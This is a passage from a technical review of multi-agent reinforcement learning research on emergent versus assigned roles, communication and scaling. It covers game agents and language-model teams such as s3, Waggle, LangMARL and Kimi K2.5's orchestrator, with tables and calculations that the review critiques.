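The evidence for emergent roles is much weaker. The reward function gives a bonus for collecting resources far from allies or close to opponents, because O'Flynn and Šiljak wanted "explorers" and "disruptors" to develop. One ally got 78.64% of its reward from the bonus for distance, while the other agents had a more even mix. But the allies do not learn, and each new copy overwrites their previous weights. That ally's behaviour may come from random changes in its weights or from where it happened to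 be, and neither would be a role that emerged from reward-driven learning. The experiment includes no team with assigned explorers and disruptors. O'Flynn and Šiljak left larger teams to future work, so their claim about scaling is an untested argument.

Assigned roles also require extra training. In *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) train agents to collect objects while a manager assigns each one the whole area or its left, right, upper or lower half. An agent earns nothing for objects outside its assigned region. With these five options, $N$ agents can receive $M = 5^N$ combinations of instructions, and Takahagi and colleagues calculate how many training episodes a team needs to encounter every combination at least once with 99% probability.

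The calculation is simple to approximate. If each episode draws one of the $M$ combinations at random, the chance that $T$ episodes all miss a particular one is about $e^{-T/M}$. The expected number of missed combinations is then $M e^{-T/M}$, and setting this to 0.01 gives

$$T \approx M \ln(100M)$$

| Agents | Combinations of instructions | Episodes to meet them all | Situations one agent can face |
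|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 1,174 | 75 |
| 4 | 625 | 6,894 | 175 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 39,517 | 350 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 222,756 | 630 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 6,826,419 | 1,650 |

The second and third columns are from Takahagi and colleagues, who conclude that retraining for every team size takes too many resources. The last column suggests that the problem is less severe. In their design, an agent sees its own instruction and a single map that sums its teammates' instructions, so it cannot tell which teammate has which region. With eight agents, each can face at most 5 × 330 = 1,650 situations. An agent that learns to respond to the map need not practise all 390,625 combinations.

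### When messages are worth sending

In *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that messages helped more in small StarCraft battles when agents followed similar paths than when they specialised, even though specialists each know something that the others do not. They measured how much of the area that two agents can see is visible to both, which is larger when the agents' paths are similar. They advise against communication when this overlap is below about 30%.

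They also tested the idea without messages by changing how far each unit could see. The table gives the reward at the end of training in five of their six battles.

| Battle | Overlap | Sight range 6 | Sight range 9 | Sight range 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 marines against 5 | 0.47 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| 4 different units against 3 | 0.41 | 19.5 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| 4 different units against 4 | 0.25 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
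| 3 ranged units against 5 | 0.21 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| 4 different units against 5 | 0.18 | 17.7 | 15.3 | 10.4 |

Seeing further helped agents slightly when the overlap was large and hurt them badly when it was small. More information can make a good policy harder to find, even though it cannot make the best possible policy worse, because an agent could always ignore it. Early in training the network is close to random, and it has to learn whether each extra input is relevant. Some of the penalty might therefore disappear with longer training.

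Overlap also falls as the enemy gets stronger in the three battles with four different units, so part of the effect may come from difficulty. And overlap is an imperfect measure of roles, because two onion cooks at opposite ends of a large kitchen see different things but do the same job.

*GRDC* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea, in which agents exchange messages only with teammates in the same learned role. Each agent first condenses its own history of observations and actions into a list of numbers, then adds a weighted average of the lists of the teammates it can see. The algorithm compares the result with ten stored lists, called prototypes, one for each role, and the agent usually takes the role that matches best. The agent then receives messages from the others in that role and chooses its action.

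Gao and colleagues' method, GRDC, uses information about nearby teammates to assign roles because agents that behave alike may not be working together. In their example, two melee fighters do the same thing at opposite ends of a battle, and a method that sorts agents by their actions would give them the same role. When Gao and colleagues removed the information about neighbours in a predator-prey game, GRDC did worse than plain MAPPO, which has neither roles nor messages.

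Three training terms keep the roles useful. One encourages the team to spread over several roles, another pushes the prototypes apart, and the last deletes roles that hardly any agent uses. Without them, the roles can collapse. Removing any one term lowered performance in the predator game by 30% to 38%. Removing all three lowered it by 68%, which works out to a reward of about −2.24 per step, compared with −1.96 for MAPPO, which has no roles. Roles that the algorithm does not maintain can therefore perform worse than no roles.

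Gao and colleagues tested GRDC on the randomised battles of SMACv2. The table averages the win rates they report over the game's three factions.

| Method | Roles | Messages | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 | 20 against 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRDC | Learned | Within a role | 63.8% | 60.2% | 17.7% |
| MASIA | None | Dense | 43.7% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| MAPPO | None | None | 54.1% | 34.2% | 4.2% |
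| Zeng and colleagues' method | Learned | None | 31.5% | 28.1% | 0% |
| RODE | Learned | None | 19.3% | 4.9% | 0% |

This is some of the best evidence on learned roles in teams of up to 20 agents. GRDC's win rate barely fell between five and ten agents, while MAPPO's fell by a third. But the two methods that learn roles and send no messages did worse than MAPPO at every size, and MASIA, which has messages and no roles, came closest to GRDC in the larger battles. Messages therefore seem to account for much of GRDC's advantage as the team grows. In the largest battles the team also faces three extra enemies, so team size does not fully explain the steep drop there. All the methods used the same settings, which may not have suited RODE and Zeng and colleagues' method.

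In a separate test, Gao and colleagues removed the messages from GRDC but kept the roles. Performance in the predator game fell by 29% but stayed above MAPPO's. The drop shows that the messages help, but not whether limiting them to one role helps, because the researchers did not run a version of GRDC in which every agent sends messages to all the others.

The GRDC paper describes the method's computation as growing in proportion to team size, compared with the square of team size for MASIA and others. That holds only while each role has a small, constant number of members. GRDC has at most ten roles and deletes some of them, so its roles must grow with the team. If 64 agents divide into 16 roles of four, they exchange 192 messages per decision, compared with 960 if they divide into four roles of 16. With a fixed number of roles, the total again grows with the square of team size. Agents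 also need their neighbours' lists before they can choose a role, and need to know who else is in it, so GRDC requires more communication than the messages within each role.

### Getting more from each message

Zhang, Yu and Zhong (2025), in *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose measuring efficiency as the team's success rate divided by the number of messages it sends, counting a message to each recipient separately. They applied this measure to five algorithms in a game where five cars have to cross a road junction. If every car messages every other car, one round takes 20 messages and two rounds take 40.

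The second round reduced efficiency by 29% to 50%, depending on the algorithm. It raised CommNet's success rate from 72% to 99%, but IC3Net's stayed at 88%.

Zhang and colleagues then kept one round and added two terms to the training loss, one to make messages more compact and one to make the agents' messages differ from one another. All five algorithms reached between 95% and 100% success, about as good as or better than two rounds without the terms. Training also settled sooner in most cases, but TarMAC took about 1,300 training epochs instead of 480.

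Zhang and colleagues interpret different messages as a sign of specialisation, but the cars all have the same job, so their messages can differ simply because the cars are in different places. The efficiency measure also cannot compare a team that sends messages with one that agreed on its roles beforehand and sends none, because the silent team's score would require dividing by zero.

### What happens as teams grow

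Adding agents can produce specialisation by itself. Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla (2020), in *Individual Specialization in Multi-Task Environments with Multiagent Reinforcement Learners*, trained agents to carry items from one area to a second and then from the second to a third. Each agent learned independently from its own reward. They measured an agent's specialisation by how often it did each of the two tasks, $t_1$ and $t_2$:

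$$S = \frac{|t_1 - t_2|}{t_1 + t_2}$$

An agent that does the first task 80 times and the second 20 times scores 0.6. On an eight-by-eight grid, two agents shared both tasks fairly evenly, while a team of six divided most of the work by task.

Six agents on 64 squares often block one another, so this result fits the evidence from the kitchens, where crowding favours specialists. It does not show that the specialists earned more than six all-round carriers would have. The score can also be misleading, because six agents that all do the first task would each score 1 even though none of them does the second.

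Larger teams were also harder to train. One of the two learning algorithms reduced every agent's random actions on the same schedule, so all the agents became predictable at the same time. The team's total reward dropped until the agents had adjusted to one another. The other algorithm lets each agent's randomness fall at its own pace, and training with it was much more stable.

Assigned roles do not prevent this difficulty. Hong also trained larger StarCraft teams with given role labels, keeping each role equally common and enlarging the enemy team to match. Every team trained for 2 million steps. With attention, the win rate fell from 79.4% with three units a side to 38.0% with six and 11.0% with nine. With the plain network, it fell from 48.0% to 36.3% and 6.0%. Hong ran teams without labels only at the smallest size, so the experiment cannot show whether labels become more or less useful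 as teams grow.

The steep decline probably has more to do with training time than with the roles. Ellis and colleagues trained for five times as many steps and saw no such drop in their even battles, but they used different maps, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even with assigned roles, a large team clearly still needs a lot of training.

### Moving a trained team to a new size

Many trained teams cannot change size because each agent's network usually has a fixed number of inputs for each teammate, so a network built for four agents has no inputs for a fifth. For this reason, Patil and colleagues could run MAPPO and similar methods only at the team size used in training. A network can avoid this limit by treating teammates as a set of any size or by combining them into a single representation.

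Hong's attention network is of the first kind. After training with three units a side, it won 22.4% of battles with nine a side without further training. Teams trained with nine a side won half as many, 11.0%, although both figures varied a lot between runs. With six a side, the transferred teams won 21.2%, well below the 38.0% won by teams trained at that size. The plain network, which reserves empty places for extra teammates, won only about 8% at either larger size.

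Takahagi and colleagues showed all teammates in one layer of each agent's image input, so the input size stays the same for any number of agents. They trained four agents with separate networks for 30,000 episodes, then copied one agent's network to every member of a new team. They compared these teams with teams trained at the same size, in which each agent learned its own network.

| Team size | Reward, own networks | Reward, copied network | Episodes of training for own networks |
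|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 103.1 | 116.1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 141.5 | 131.5 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 145.6 | 140.3 | 50,000 |

The figures for copied networks are averages over the four possible source networks. Copying reduced performance by 7% at the original team size, where the only change was replacing four different networks with copies of one, and by 4% with five agents. It improved performance with three agents, partly because the copied network had three times as much training.

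The teams with separate networks had developed a division of work that nobody had assigned. When several agents were assigned to the left half, each tended to settle in its own part of it. The copied agents spread evenly over the left half instead. Copying therefore erased the emergent division within the assigned one, but the team lost only a few per cent of its reward. Part of the assigned structure survived. An agent assigned to the whole area moved to the half that its teammates had neglected, including in teams of six and eight. Takahagi and colleagues checked those larger teams by plotting where agents collected objects, but did not compare them with a trained team.

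A copied network is also a good starting point for more training. Five agents that began with copies needed 5,000 further episodes to overtake agents that had learned from scratch for 50,000, a saving that Takahagi and colleagues report as 90%. That figure leaves out the 30,000 episodes used to train the original four-agent network, which bring the total to 35,000 and the saving to 30%. Three agents needed only 10,000 episodes to learn from scratch, so copying saves training there only if the four-agent network already exists or is used for several team sizes. More training did not always help. The five-agent team's reward peaked at 161.4 after 20,000 episodes and fell to 150.0 after 50,000.

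### Carrying role assignment to larger teams

Nguyen and colleagues transfer the rule for assigning roles from small teams to larger ones. They change the mixing network, the part of QMIX that combines the agents' scores during training. Their version takes every agent's observation as input and, for each role, gives each agent a share, with the shares adding up to 1. Adding an agent adds one share per role but no new weights, so a mixing network from a small team also fits a large one.

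Another training term, the discount factor, gives roles different time horizons. A guard has to value rewards far in the future, while a hunter can concentrate on the next few steps. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 0.5% with a factor of 0.9.

In a StarCraft test, each side had to attack and also protect its own buildings. The team trained first with three marines against four, then five against six, and finally nine against ten. At the two larger sizes it outperformed QMIX, ROMA and a method that transfers only the agents' own policies. Without the term for time horizons, the nine marines learned nothing useful. The agents trained again at each size, starting from the transferred rule rather than relying on it alone. None of the teams had assigned guards and attackers, although that is an obvious division to try on this map.

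*CORD* tests teams at new sizes without more training. A controller reads the observations of all the agents and gives each one a role, and each agent then acts on its role and its own observation. The roles are learned, but the controller assigns them while the team works, so CORD still needs the messages that central assignment requires. With eight agents and a separate controller, each round of role assignment takes 16 messages.

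Besides the team's score, the controller earns two bonuses. One rewards it for basing an agent's role on what the other agents are doing. The other rewards it for giving agents different roles. If $d$ is the distance between the role distributions of two agents, the second bonus for a pair is

$$1 - e^{-2d}$$

which is 0 when their roles are the same and approaches 1 as they move apart. In a larger team the bonus is the determinant of a table of similarities, and this is 0 whenever any two agents have exactly the same role distribution. That could become a problem as teams grow, because a team of 20 usually needs several agents in the same job. The CORD experiments stop at eight agents.

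The StarCraft agents trained in teams of three to seven and then fought in teams of two and eight. CORD won 49.1% and 71.3% of the two kinds of eight-agent battles, compared with 37.0% and 61.2% for COPA, an earlier method with a central coach. CORD had the highest win rate in eight of the 12 tests with new team sizes or new teammates. ROMA, whose agents work out their own roles without a coordinator, won about 5% of the eight-agent battles. Its designers did not build it for changing team sizes, so this result is weak evidence about emergent roles in general. Still, CORD adapted best in these tests and relied on a coordinator with a view of the whole team. The paper names this dependence as CORD's main limitation.

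*CORD* also tests a control version that draws roles at random. In a resource-collection game, a team of six agents that had trained in teams of two to four scored 140.1 with random roles and 210.5 with CORD's. Both versions had roles, so the gain came from how CORD chose them. Roles written by a designer would have been a harder test.

### Losing a member or gaining a stranger

When a specialist drops out, what the team loses depends on where the skill is stored. If every agent has its own network and the bowl cook drops out, the onion cook may never have practised with bowls. If the cooks share one network, the remaining cook has the weights for both jobs and only has to notice that the bowls need attention. Assigned roles can move to another agent straight away if the designer has planned for it, as when a robot soccer team stores a list of positions to leave empty.

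Training with several team sizes helps a policy cope with the loss of agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) compared two policies for drones that collect data, one trained only with five drones and the other with varying numbers. Neither policy encountered drone failures in training. In tests that started with five drones and in which drones failed at random, the first policy's success rate fell sharply as failures became more likely, while the second's stayed high. A team of five that loses a drone becomes a team of four, a size the second policy had already trained with.

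A team can sometimes reorganise even when it cannot replace a missing skill. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains StarCraft agents against an attack that disrupts coordination between groups of teammates, then disables one agent. In one replay, the disabled agent is the team's only healer. The injured units fall back, the healthier ones hold the front, and some of the team attack the enemy's healer to make the fight more even. In another battle, a team of eight marines loses one, and the healthiest again takes the front. These are single battles, but in both, roles follow each unit's health and can therefore pass from one agent to another.

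Learned roles can also break down after a team loses units. Nguyen and colleagues watched replays of ROMA teams on a difficult mixed map and saw that once several units had died, the survivors retreated to a corner where the enemy could not see them. Retreating keeps individual agents alive, but the team can no longer win, and the rest of the battle provides almost no useful training data. A team with Nguyen and colleagues' mixing network kept fighting, although it had not learned to win on that map either.

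Unfamiliar teammates are harder to handle than missing ones because they may follow different conventions. In the CORD experiments, a trained policy controlled only some of the agents, and the rest were unfamiliar agents built into the game. Every method did worse with these agents than with its own teammates. The table shows the scores of six-agent teams in the resource-collection game.

| Source of the roles | All six from the trained team | Some unfamiliar teammates |
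|---|---|---|
| Random | 140.1 | 132.8 |
| Learned from the score alone | 202.1 | 113.0 |
| Learned with CORD's two bonuses | 210.5 | 166.3 |

Roles learned from the score alone worked far better than random roles with familiar teammates, but worse with unfamiliar teammates. Apparently, the controller had learned a division of work that relied on how its own teammates behave, while agents trained with random roles depended less on their teammates' habits. CORD's bonuses recovered much of the loss, but its score still fell by about a fifth.

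## Language-model teams trained without assigned roles

Unlike the agents in the kitchen and battle games, a language model can already follow written instructions, use software tools and write messages that a teammate can understand when team training begins. Researchers can therefore give several copies of one model a shared goal and a way to exchange messages, and let training determine how the copies organise themselves.

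*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this idea. Its method, s³, trains a team of identical copies of a language model with no leader, roles or turn order. Each agent works on its own copy of the task, can message one teammate or all of them, and chooses when to read the messages it receives. The agents work at the same time, and none can see another's reasoning.

The agents get new names for every attempt, drawn at random from agent_1 to agent_64, and each sees its teammates listed in a shuffled order. This stops them from learning a rule such as "agent_1 goes first".

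### How s³ trains a team

Each of the $N$ agents may generate up to $L$ tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let $S$ be 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ be the fraction of the team's total allowance, $NL$, that its agents use between them, capped at 1. Every agent receives the same reward:

$$R = S\,(1 - \lambda u)$$

Jha and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.25. A team of four agents with 8,192 tokens each has a total allowance of 32,768. A team that succeeds after using half of it earns $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$, and one that succeeds after using all of it earns 0.75. A team that fails earns 0 however many tokens it uses. If failures also carried a token penalty, a team that was likely to fail would do best to give up early.

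The reward depends on the team's best answer. Summing over all members' answers would reward a team simply for being large. Averaging over them would reward each agent for being right itself, and the researchers expect that agents would then solve the problem separately before arguing towards a consensus.

For each problem, eight separate teams make an attempt. The algorithm compares each team's reward $R_g$ with the mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of the eight rewards:

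$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two teams succeed with a reward of 0.875 and six fail. The mean is about 0.22 and the standard deviation about 0.38, so the successful teams have an advantage of 1.7 and the failed teams −0.6. Training makes every token generated by a successful team more likely and every token generated by a failed team less likely.

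The algorithm gives every agent in a team the same advantage, so in a winning team an agent that did nothing useful gets as much credit as the one that found the answer. Only comparison across many teams corrects this error. If all eight teams fail, their advantage is zero and the agents learn nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 3%, roughly where training on the task below began, only about 22% of groups of eight contain at least one success.

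### Sharing numbers

In the number-sharing task, each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 99, written in words. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order, which requires that agent to learn the other three. Jha and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The instructions included an example message announcing a number, so the agents had to learn to exchange numbers reliably but did not have to come up with the idea themselves.

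The teams solved 1.6% of the test problems before training and 93% after 200 rounds. Two other sets of teams trained on the same number of attempts. One set learned by imitating successful teams, including their redundant messages, and solved 35%. In the other set, each agent could still send messages but earned a reward only for its own correct list, and these teams solved 13%.

The training records show that, at first, about half of the shared-reward teams had an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others used direct messages. Teams then switched to broadcasts, which they often repeated, and by the end every agent broadcast once in about 80% of teams. In the first half of training, when this pattern was still rare, teams that used it succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that used direct messages on the same problem. In the second half, most of the remaining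 failures were copying mistakes by agents that had received every number.

Agents rewarded individually increasingly waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent anything. Late in training, silent agents were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, but their teams succeeded less often. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, as cleaning the water does in Cleanup.

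Deliberate free-riding probably doesn't fully explain the silence. In their reasoning, the silent agents mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns and planned to send their number in 47%. Often a notification about a teammate's message interrupted an agent before it had sent its own. Of the interrupted agents, 54% never sent a message, compared with 16% of the others. Individual reward gave the agents no reason to unlearn the habit of staying silent after an interruption.

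Jha and colleagues write that s³ agents exhibit emergent roles, but the number-sharing teams show none. In the best teams, every agent does the same thing, broadcasting once and then listening. The agents differed most under individual reward, where a few sent most of the messages and the rest sent little or nothing. Specialisation measured from the messages would have been highest in the failing teams.

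### Why gathering information gets harder in larger teams

Jha and colleagues trained every s³ team with four agents, then tested the same weights in teams of up to 16. In number sharing, s³ led the imitation method by 80 percentage points with six agents, 53 with eight and 18 with twelve. Every method did badly with 16. According to the paper's summary, s³ solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest baseline with eight agents, twice the training size. The ratio is that large because the baseline solved only about 2%.

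A short calculation shows why size hurts. Suppose an agent correctly receives any one teammate's number with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then has all $N-1$ numbers with probability $q^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ agents could be the one that collects everything, and the chance that at least one does is no larger than the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(N) \le \min\left(1,\; N q^{N-1}\right)$$

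| Agents | Chance that a given agent has every number, $q = 0.8$ | Upper limit for the team, $q = 0.8$ | Chance that a given agent has every number, $q = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

The limit is only an upper bound, and for small teams it is too loose to rule anything out. The true chance can be far lower because the agents' failures overlap. If one agent forgets to broadcast its number, all its teammates lack it, so having many possible collectors does not help.

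Assigning one agent to collect the numbers would not avoid the problem, since that agent also needs $N-1$ successful transfers. Having the collector ask again for missing numbers could help. If each try succeeds 80% of the time, three tries raise the chance of getting a particular number to 99.2%, and a collector with 15 teammates would get every number 89% of the time.

The collector would have to notice which numbers were missing, and this also gets harder as the team grows. Jha and colleagues point out that there are 8 possible sets of teammates an agent may have heard from in a team of four, and 32,768 in a team of 16. An agent cannot practise every case, so it has to learn a general rule, such as waiting until every teammate has reported.

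### Dividing a search

In the other task, the agents search a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. The maze is a tree of 391 rooms with three doors at each junction and 27 possible exit locations. A complete search can take 780 moves, usually more than an agent's token allowance permits. All agents start in the same room and see the doors in the same order, so identical agents tend to choose the same door.

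Jha and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, and first trained it on demonstrations from four scripted explorers. The script makes each explorer announce which branch it is taking, prefer branches that nobody has claimed, and report the ones it has finished. The agents had therefore learned a designer's method of dividing the search before they received any reward. The table shows how often teams of four succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

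| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages (s³) | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Shared reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Agents trained alone, success if any of four finds the exit | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Shared reward, with messages, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |

Without messages, the team's success rate fell by 19 percentage points. Agents with messages also repeated nearly half as much of one another's work, measured by how many rooms they both visited. They succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was, while the team without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door.

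However, the silent team is a weak comparison, because it did worse than four agents that had trained alone. Those agents chose their first doors almost evenly by chance, so they also spread out. With four agents, s³ beat them by 9 points, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. With six agents, the lead was 7 points and significant. With eight it was half a point, and with 16 both methods found the exit equally often.

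Independent search improves so quickly with team size that coordination can add little. If one agent finds the exit a third of the time, at least one of four independent agents finds it 80% of the time, and at least one of eight finds it 96% of the time. Messages therefore mainly let a smaller team match a larger one, as when four s³ agents nearly matched six independent ones.

Much of the teamwork came from the demonstrations. Reward training added about 5 points to their result, and the agents kept using the script's two types of message. Without demonstrations, teams reached only 13.5%, slightly less than four agents trained alone from the same starting point.

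Individual reward worked as well as shared reward here. Jha and colleagues argue that the agents have no conflict of interest because teammates' reports help each of them reach the exit. That does not fully explain why an agent would send a report, since only the agent that finds the exit earns anything. The demonstrations had already taught the agents to send messages, and perhaps training gave them too little incentive to stop.

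The agents also made a familiar mistake of identical learners. They all announced a door before reading anyone else's announcement, and 40% of the first four announcements repeated a teammate's choice, the rate expected if four agents picked at random from three doors. Assigning each agent a first door could cut this to 25%, the lowest possible rate for four agents and three doors, without any messages between agents.

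Jha and colleagues did not test a team with that kind of instruction, or one with a designated collector in the number task, so their results show that shared reward can teach coordination but not that the learned coordination is better than assigned roles. They used two tasks, small models and a single training run for each condition. The error bars come from six random seeds that varied only the tests, so they do not show how much chance in training affected the scores.

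### Cleaners, eaters and an idle cook

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play Cleanup and Overcooked, and lasting differences appeared between agents. The models have about 2 to 4 billion weights and could not play either game when choosing one move at a time. In Cleanup, one untrained model fired its cleaning beam in 96% of its decisions, often facing the wrong way, and reinforcement learning on single moves raised that share to 98%.

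Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of short tasks, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. A larger model drafted the tasks from the game's source code, and ordinary software carried out the chosen one. The menu already named the two main jobs, cleaning and eating, so training had to determine which agent would do which.

Each agent had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model that all the agents shared. Every agent learned from the team's total score, which removes the conflict of interest that individual reward creates in Cleanup. The experiment is therefore evidence about roles under shared reward and does not show that language models overcome free-riding.

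Seven agents using Qwen3-4B collected an average of 93 apples per game across five training runs. Mao and Perrault examined the agents' roles in only one run, in which three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and one hardly moved. The reported counts for the three eaters, 57 to 60 apples each, add up to far more than 93, so they cannot describe an average game. With the other three models, average scores ranged from 60 to 106, and scores varied widely between runs.

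The separate adapters were essential in this setup. When all seven agents shared one adapter, they collected 0.1 apples. The team sometimes reached about 55 during training but fell back each time, as every agent drifted towards the same job. The paper's prompts tell each agent its number, so this looks like another case where an identity label did not lead agents with shared weights to take different roles. Sharing weights did no harm in s³, probably because the task of sharing numbers requires all agents to behave alike.

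Separate adapters were not enough either. When agents wrote their chosen task in their own words instead of picking from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the average score was 60 (standard deviation 48).

In Overcooked, the same training led to a high score with little teamwork. The Asymmetric Advantages kitchen has two halves, each with everything needed to make soup. The trained pair delivered 6.8 soups per game, up from 0.2 before training. One cook mostly loaded onions and also did the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. The cooks never passed each other anything.

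Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, but the idler may have delivered a soup or two. The cooks delivered 4 and 2 soups when each played alone, which together is close to the pair's score. Two cooks who ignored each other could have earned that score, so it is not evidence of cooperation.

In Forced Coordination, where the floor plan requires cooperation, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups and each cook alone delivered none. Removing a partner is a simple test that would also work on larger teams. If the score hardly changes, the team does not depend on that member, even if the member's behaviour looks specialised.

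### Learning through instructions or from a teacher

Training a model's weights takes a lot of computation, so some methods change the agents' instructions instead. In *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026), each agent's policy is a written text. After a set of games, a language model reads the complete record of each game and assesses in writing how each agent affected the result. Further language-model calls turn these assessments into suggested changes, merge them and rewrite each agent's text.

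LangMARL does centralized training in natural language and addresses credit assignment directly, whereas s³ gives every member of a team the same credit. In the Overcooked kitchen that requires cooperation, LangMARL earned a reward of 149 after five rounds of rewriting instructions. The best competing method, which also revises its instructions after seeing the results, earned 139, and agents with fixed instructions earned at most about 73.

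Yao and colleagues also tested teams of 10 to 20 in Pistonball, where a row of pistons works together to move a ball.

| Method | 10 agents | 12 agents | 16 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMARL | 37.2 | 29.6 | 17.2 | 22.9 |
| TextGrad, the closest competitor | 33.5 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 14.3 |
| Fixed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | −0.9 | −0.1 | −8.5 | −11.5 |

LangMARL kept its lead as the team grew, though its reward fell by more than a third between 10 and 20 agents. The result provides little evidence about emergent roles, because the agents' roles are fixed in both games and pistons cannot swap places. It shows that detailed credit can help agents perform fixed roles.

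The assessments also require a lot of computation in larger teams. The language model reads the record of the whole game once for every agent, and that record gets longer as the team grows. If its length is proportional to the size of the team, doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the amount of text the model reads.

*Waggle* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) went further in removing roles. In its method, also called Waggle, all agents follow one learned rule and have no lasting identity. Each agent sees only its own information, a few channels to neighbours and any conclusion it has provisionally adopted, and it doesn't know the team's size. In a single decision, it chooses an action, an optional message and whether to change that conclusion.

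The agents learned this rule by imitating the decisions of a larger model, GPT-4o, rather than from team reward. GPT-4o was given the same limited view as the agents. One additional training term rewarded the agents for making the same decision when their neighbours' labels or order changed, and another trained them to predict how their local situation would develop.

In the main language test, each agent holds part of the information and the team has to combine it. The table shows the share of tasks solved and, for the largest teams, the number of messages per agent.

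| Method | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents | Messages per agent, 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3% | 79.0% | 58.2% | 8.0 |
| Imitation of a teacher's full working records | 79.0% | 69.0% | 43.7% | 8.5 |
| One hand-written rule for all agents | 77.6% | 69.7% | 15.0% | 9.0 |
| No messages | 10.7% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0 |

Of everything tested in these experiments, the hand-written rule comes closest to control by a designer. It did well with 16 and 32 agents but collapsed with 64, so the learned rule's advantage came mostly from the 64-agent team. Even with 64 agents, Waggle solved only 17% of the most difficult tasks. With 128 agents and no further training, its success rate was about 48%, which is 83% of its rate with 64.

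Each agent communicates only with its neighbours, so 64 agents send about 514 messages in total, compared with 4,032 if every agent messaged every other agent once. Information can still reach the other agents through neighbours over several rounds. Waggle's better results in large teams do not contradict the bound on number sharing, because that bound assumes a single chance at each transfer. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with s³.

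Waggle also depends on fixed software that checks whether decisions are allowed, delivers messages and deletes old information. When Zou and colleagues removed its ability to handle conflicting evidence or undo earlier conclusions, teams no longer recovered after new evidence contradicted what they had concluded. The designers still do much of the organising, although they assign no roles.

Zou and colleagues prove that a shared rule like theirs cannot break a perfect symmetry without randomness, the same limit that applies to Angluin's nameless processors. Giving the agents temporary random priorities helped mainly when they had to choose a leader in a symmetrical network.

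### Training one agent to manage the others

A company can train one agent to organise the rest instead of letting equals organise themselves. Moonshot AI did this with its model Kimi K2.5. According to the company's paper, *Kimi K2.5*, an orchestrator agent learns to split a task into parts and create up to 100 sub-agents to work on them at the same time. The sub-agents do not learn during this training.

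Moonshot AI describes the system as having no predefined roles. No designer writes them in advance, but the orchestrator assigns them while the team works. The Decoder gives "physics researcher" and "fact-checker" as examples. These roles are assigned in the same sense as those in CORD, where a controller assigns them, and training is used to improve the assignment.

Training an orchestrator has its own form of collapse, which Moonshot AI calls serial collapse. The orchestrator stops delegating and works through the task one step at a time, even though it could use many agents at once. Moonshot AI says feedback from sub-agents is delayed, sparse and changeable, which makes delegation hard to learn. Doing the work itself gives the orchestrator more dependable results early in training, so it may never learn to run a team well enough to finish faster.

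Moonshot AI countered this partly through the reward, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes as a sum of three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The reward has terms for the quality of the result, parallel work and finishing. A permanent bonus for parallel work would have the same flaw as a bonus for diversity, because it could lead the orchestrator to split up tasks that one agent does better. Moonshot AI therefore sets the bonus highest early in training and then reduces it.

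An orchestrator could still collect the bonus by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful. To detect this, Moonshot AI counts critical steps, which are the steps in the longest chain that must run one after another. If 20 sub-agents take 50 steps each at the same time, they take 1,000 steps in total but only 50 critical ones. Useless sub-agents add to the total without shortening the chain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the public material is not detailed enough for others to reproduce the training.

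The training tasks also encourage delegation. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes tasks such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files, which are hard for one agent to finish within the step limit. The instructions never tell the model to work in parallel. Working alone is a poor strategy on these tasks, as it is in the kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

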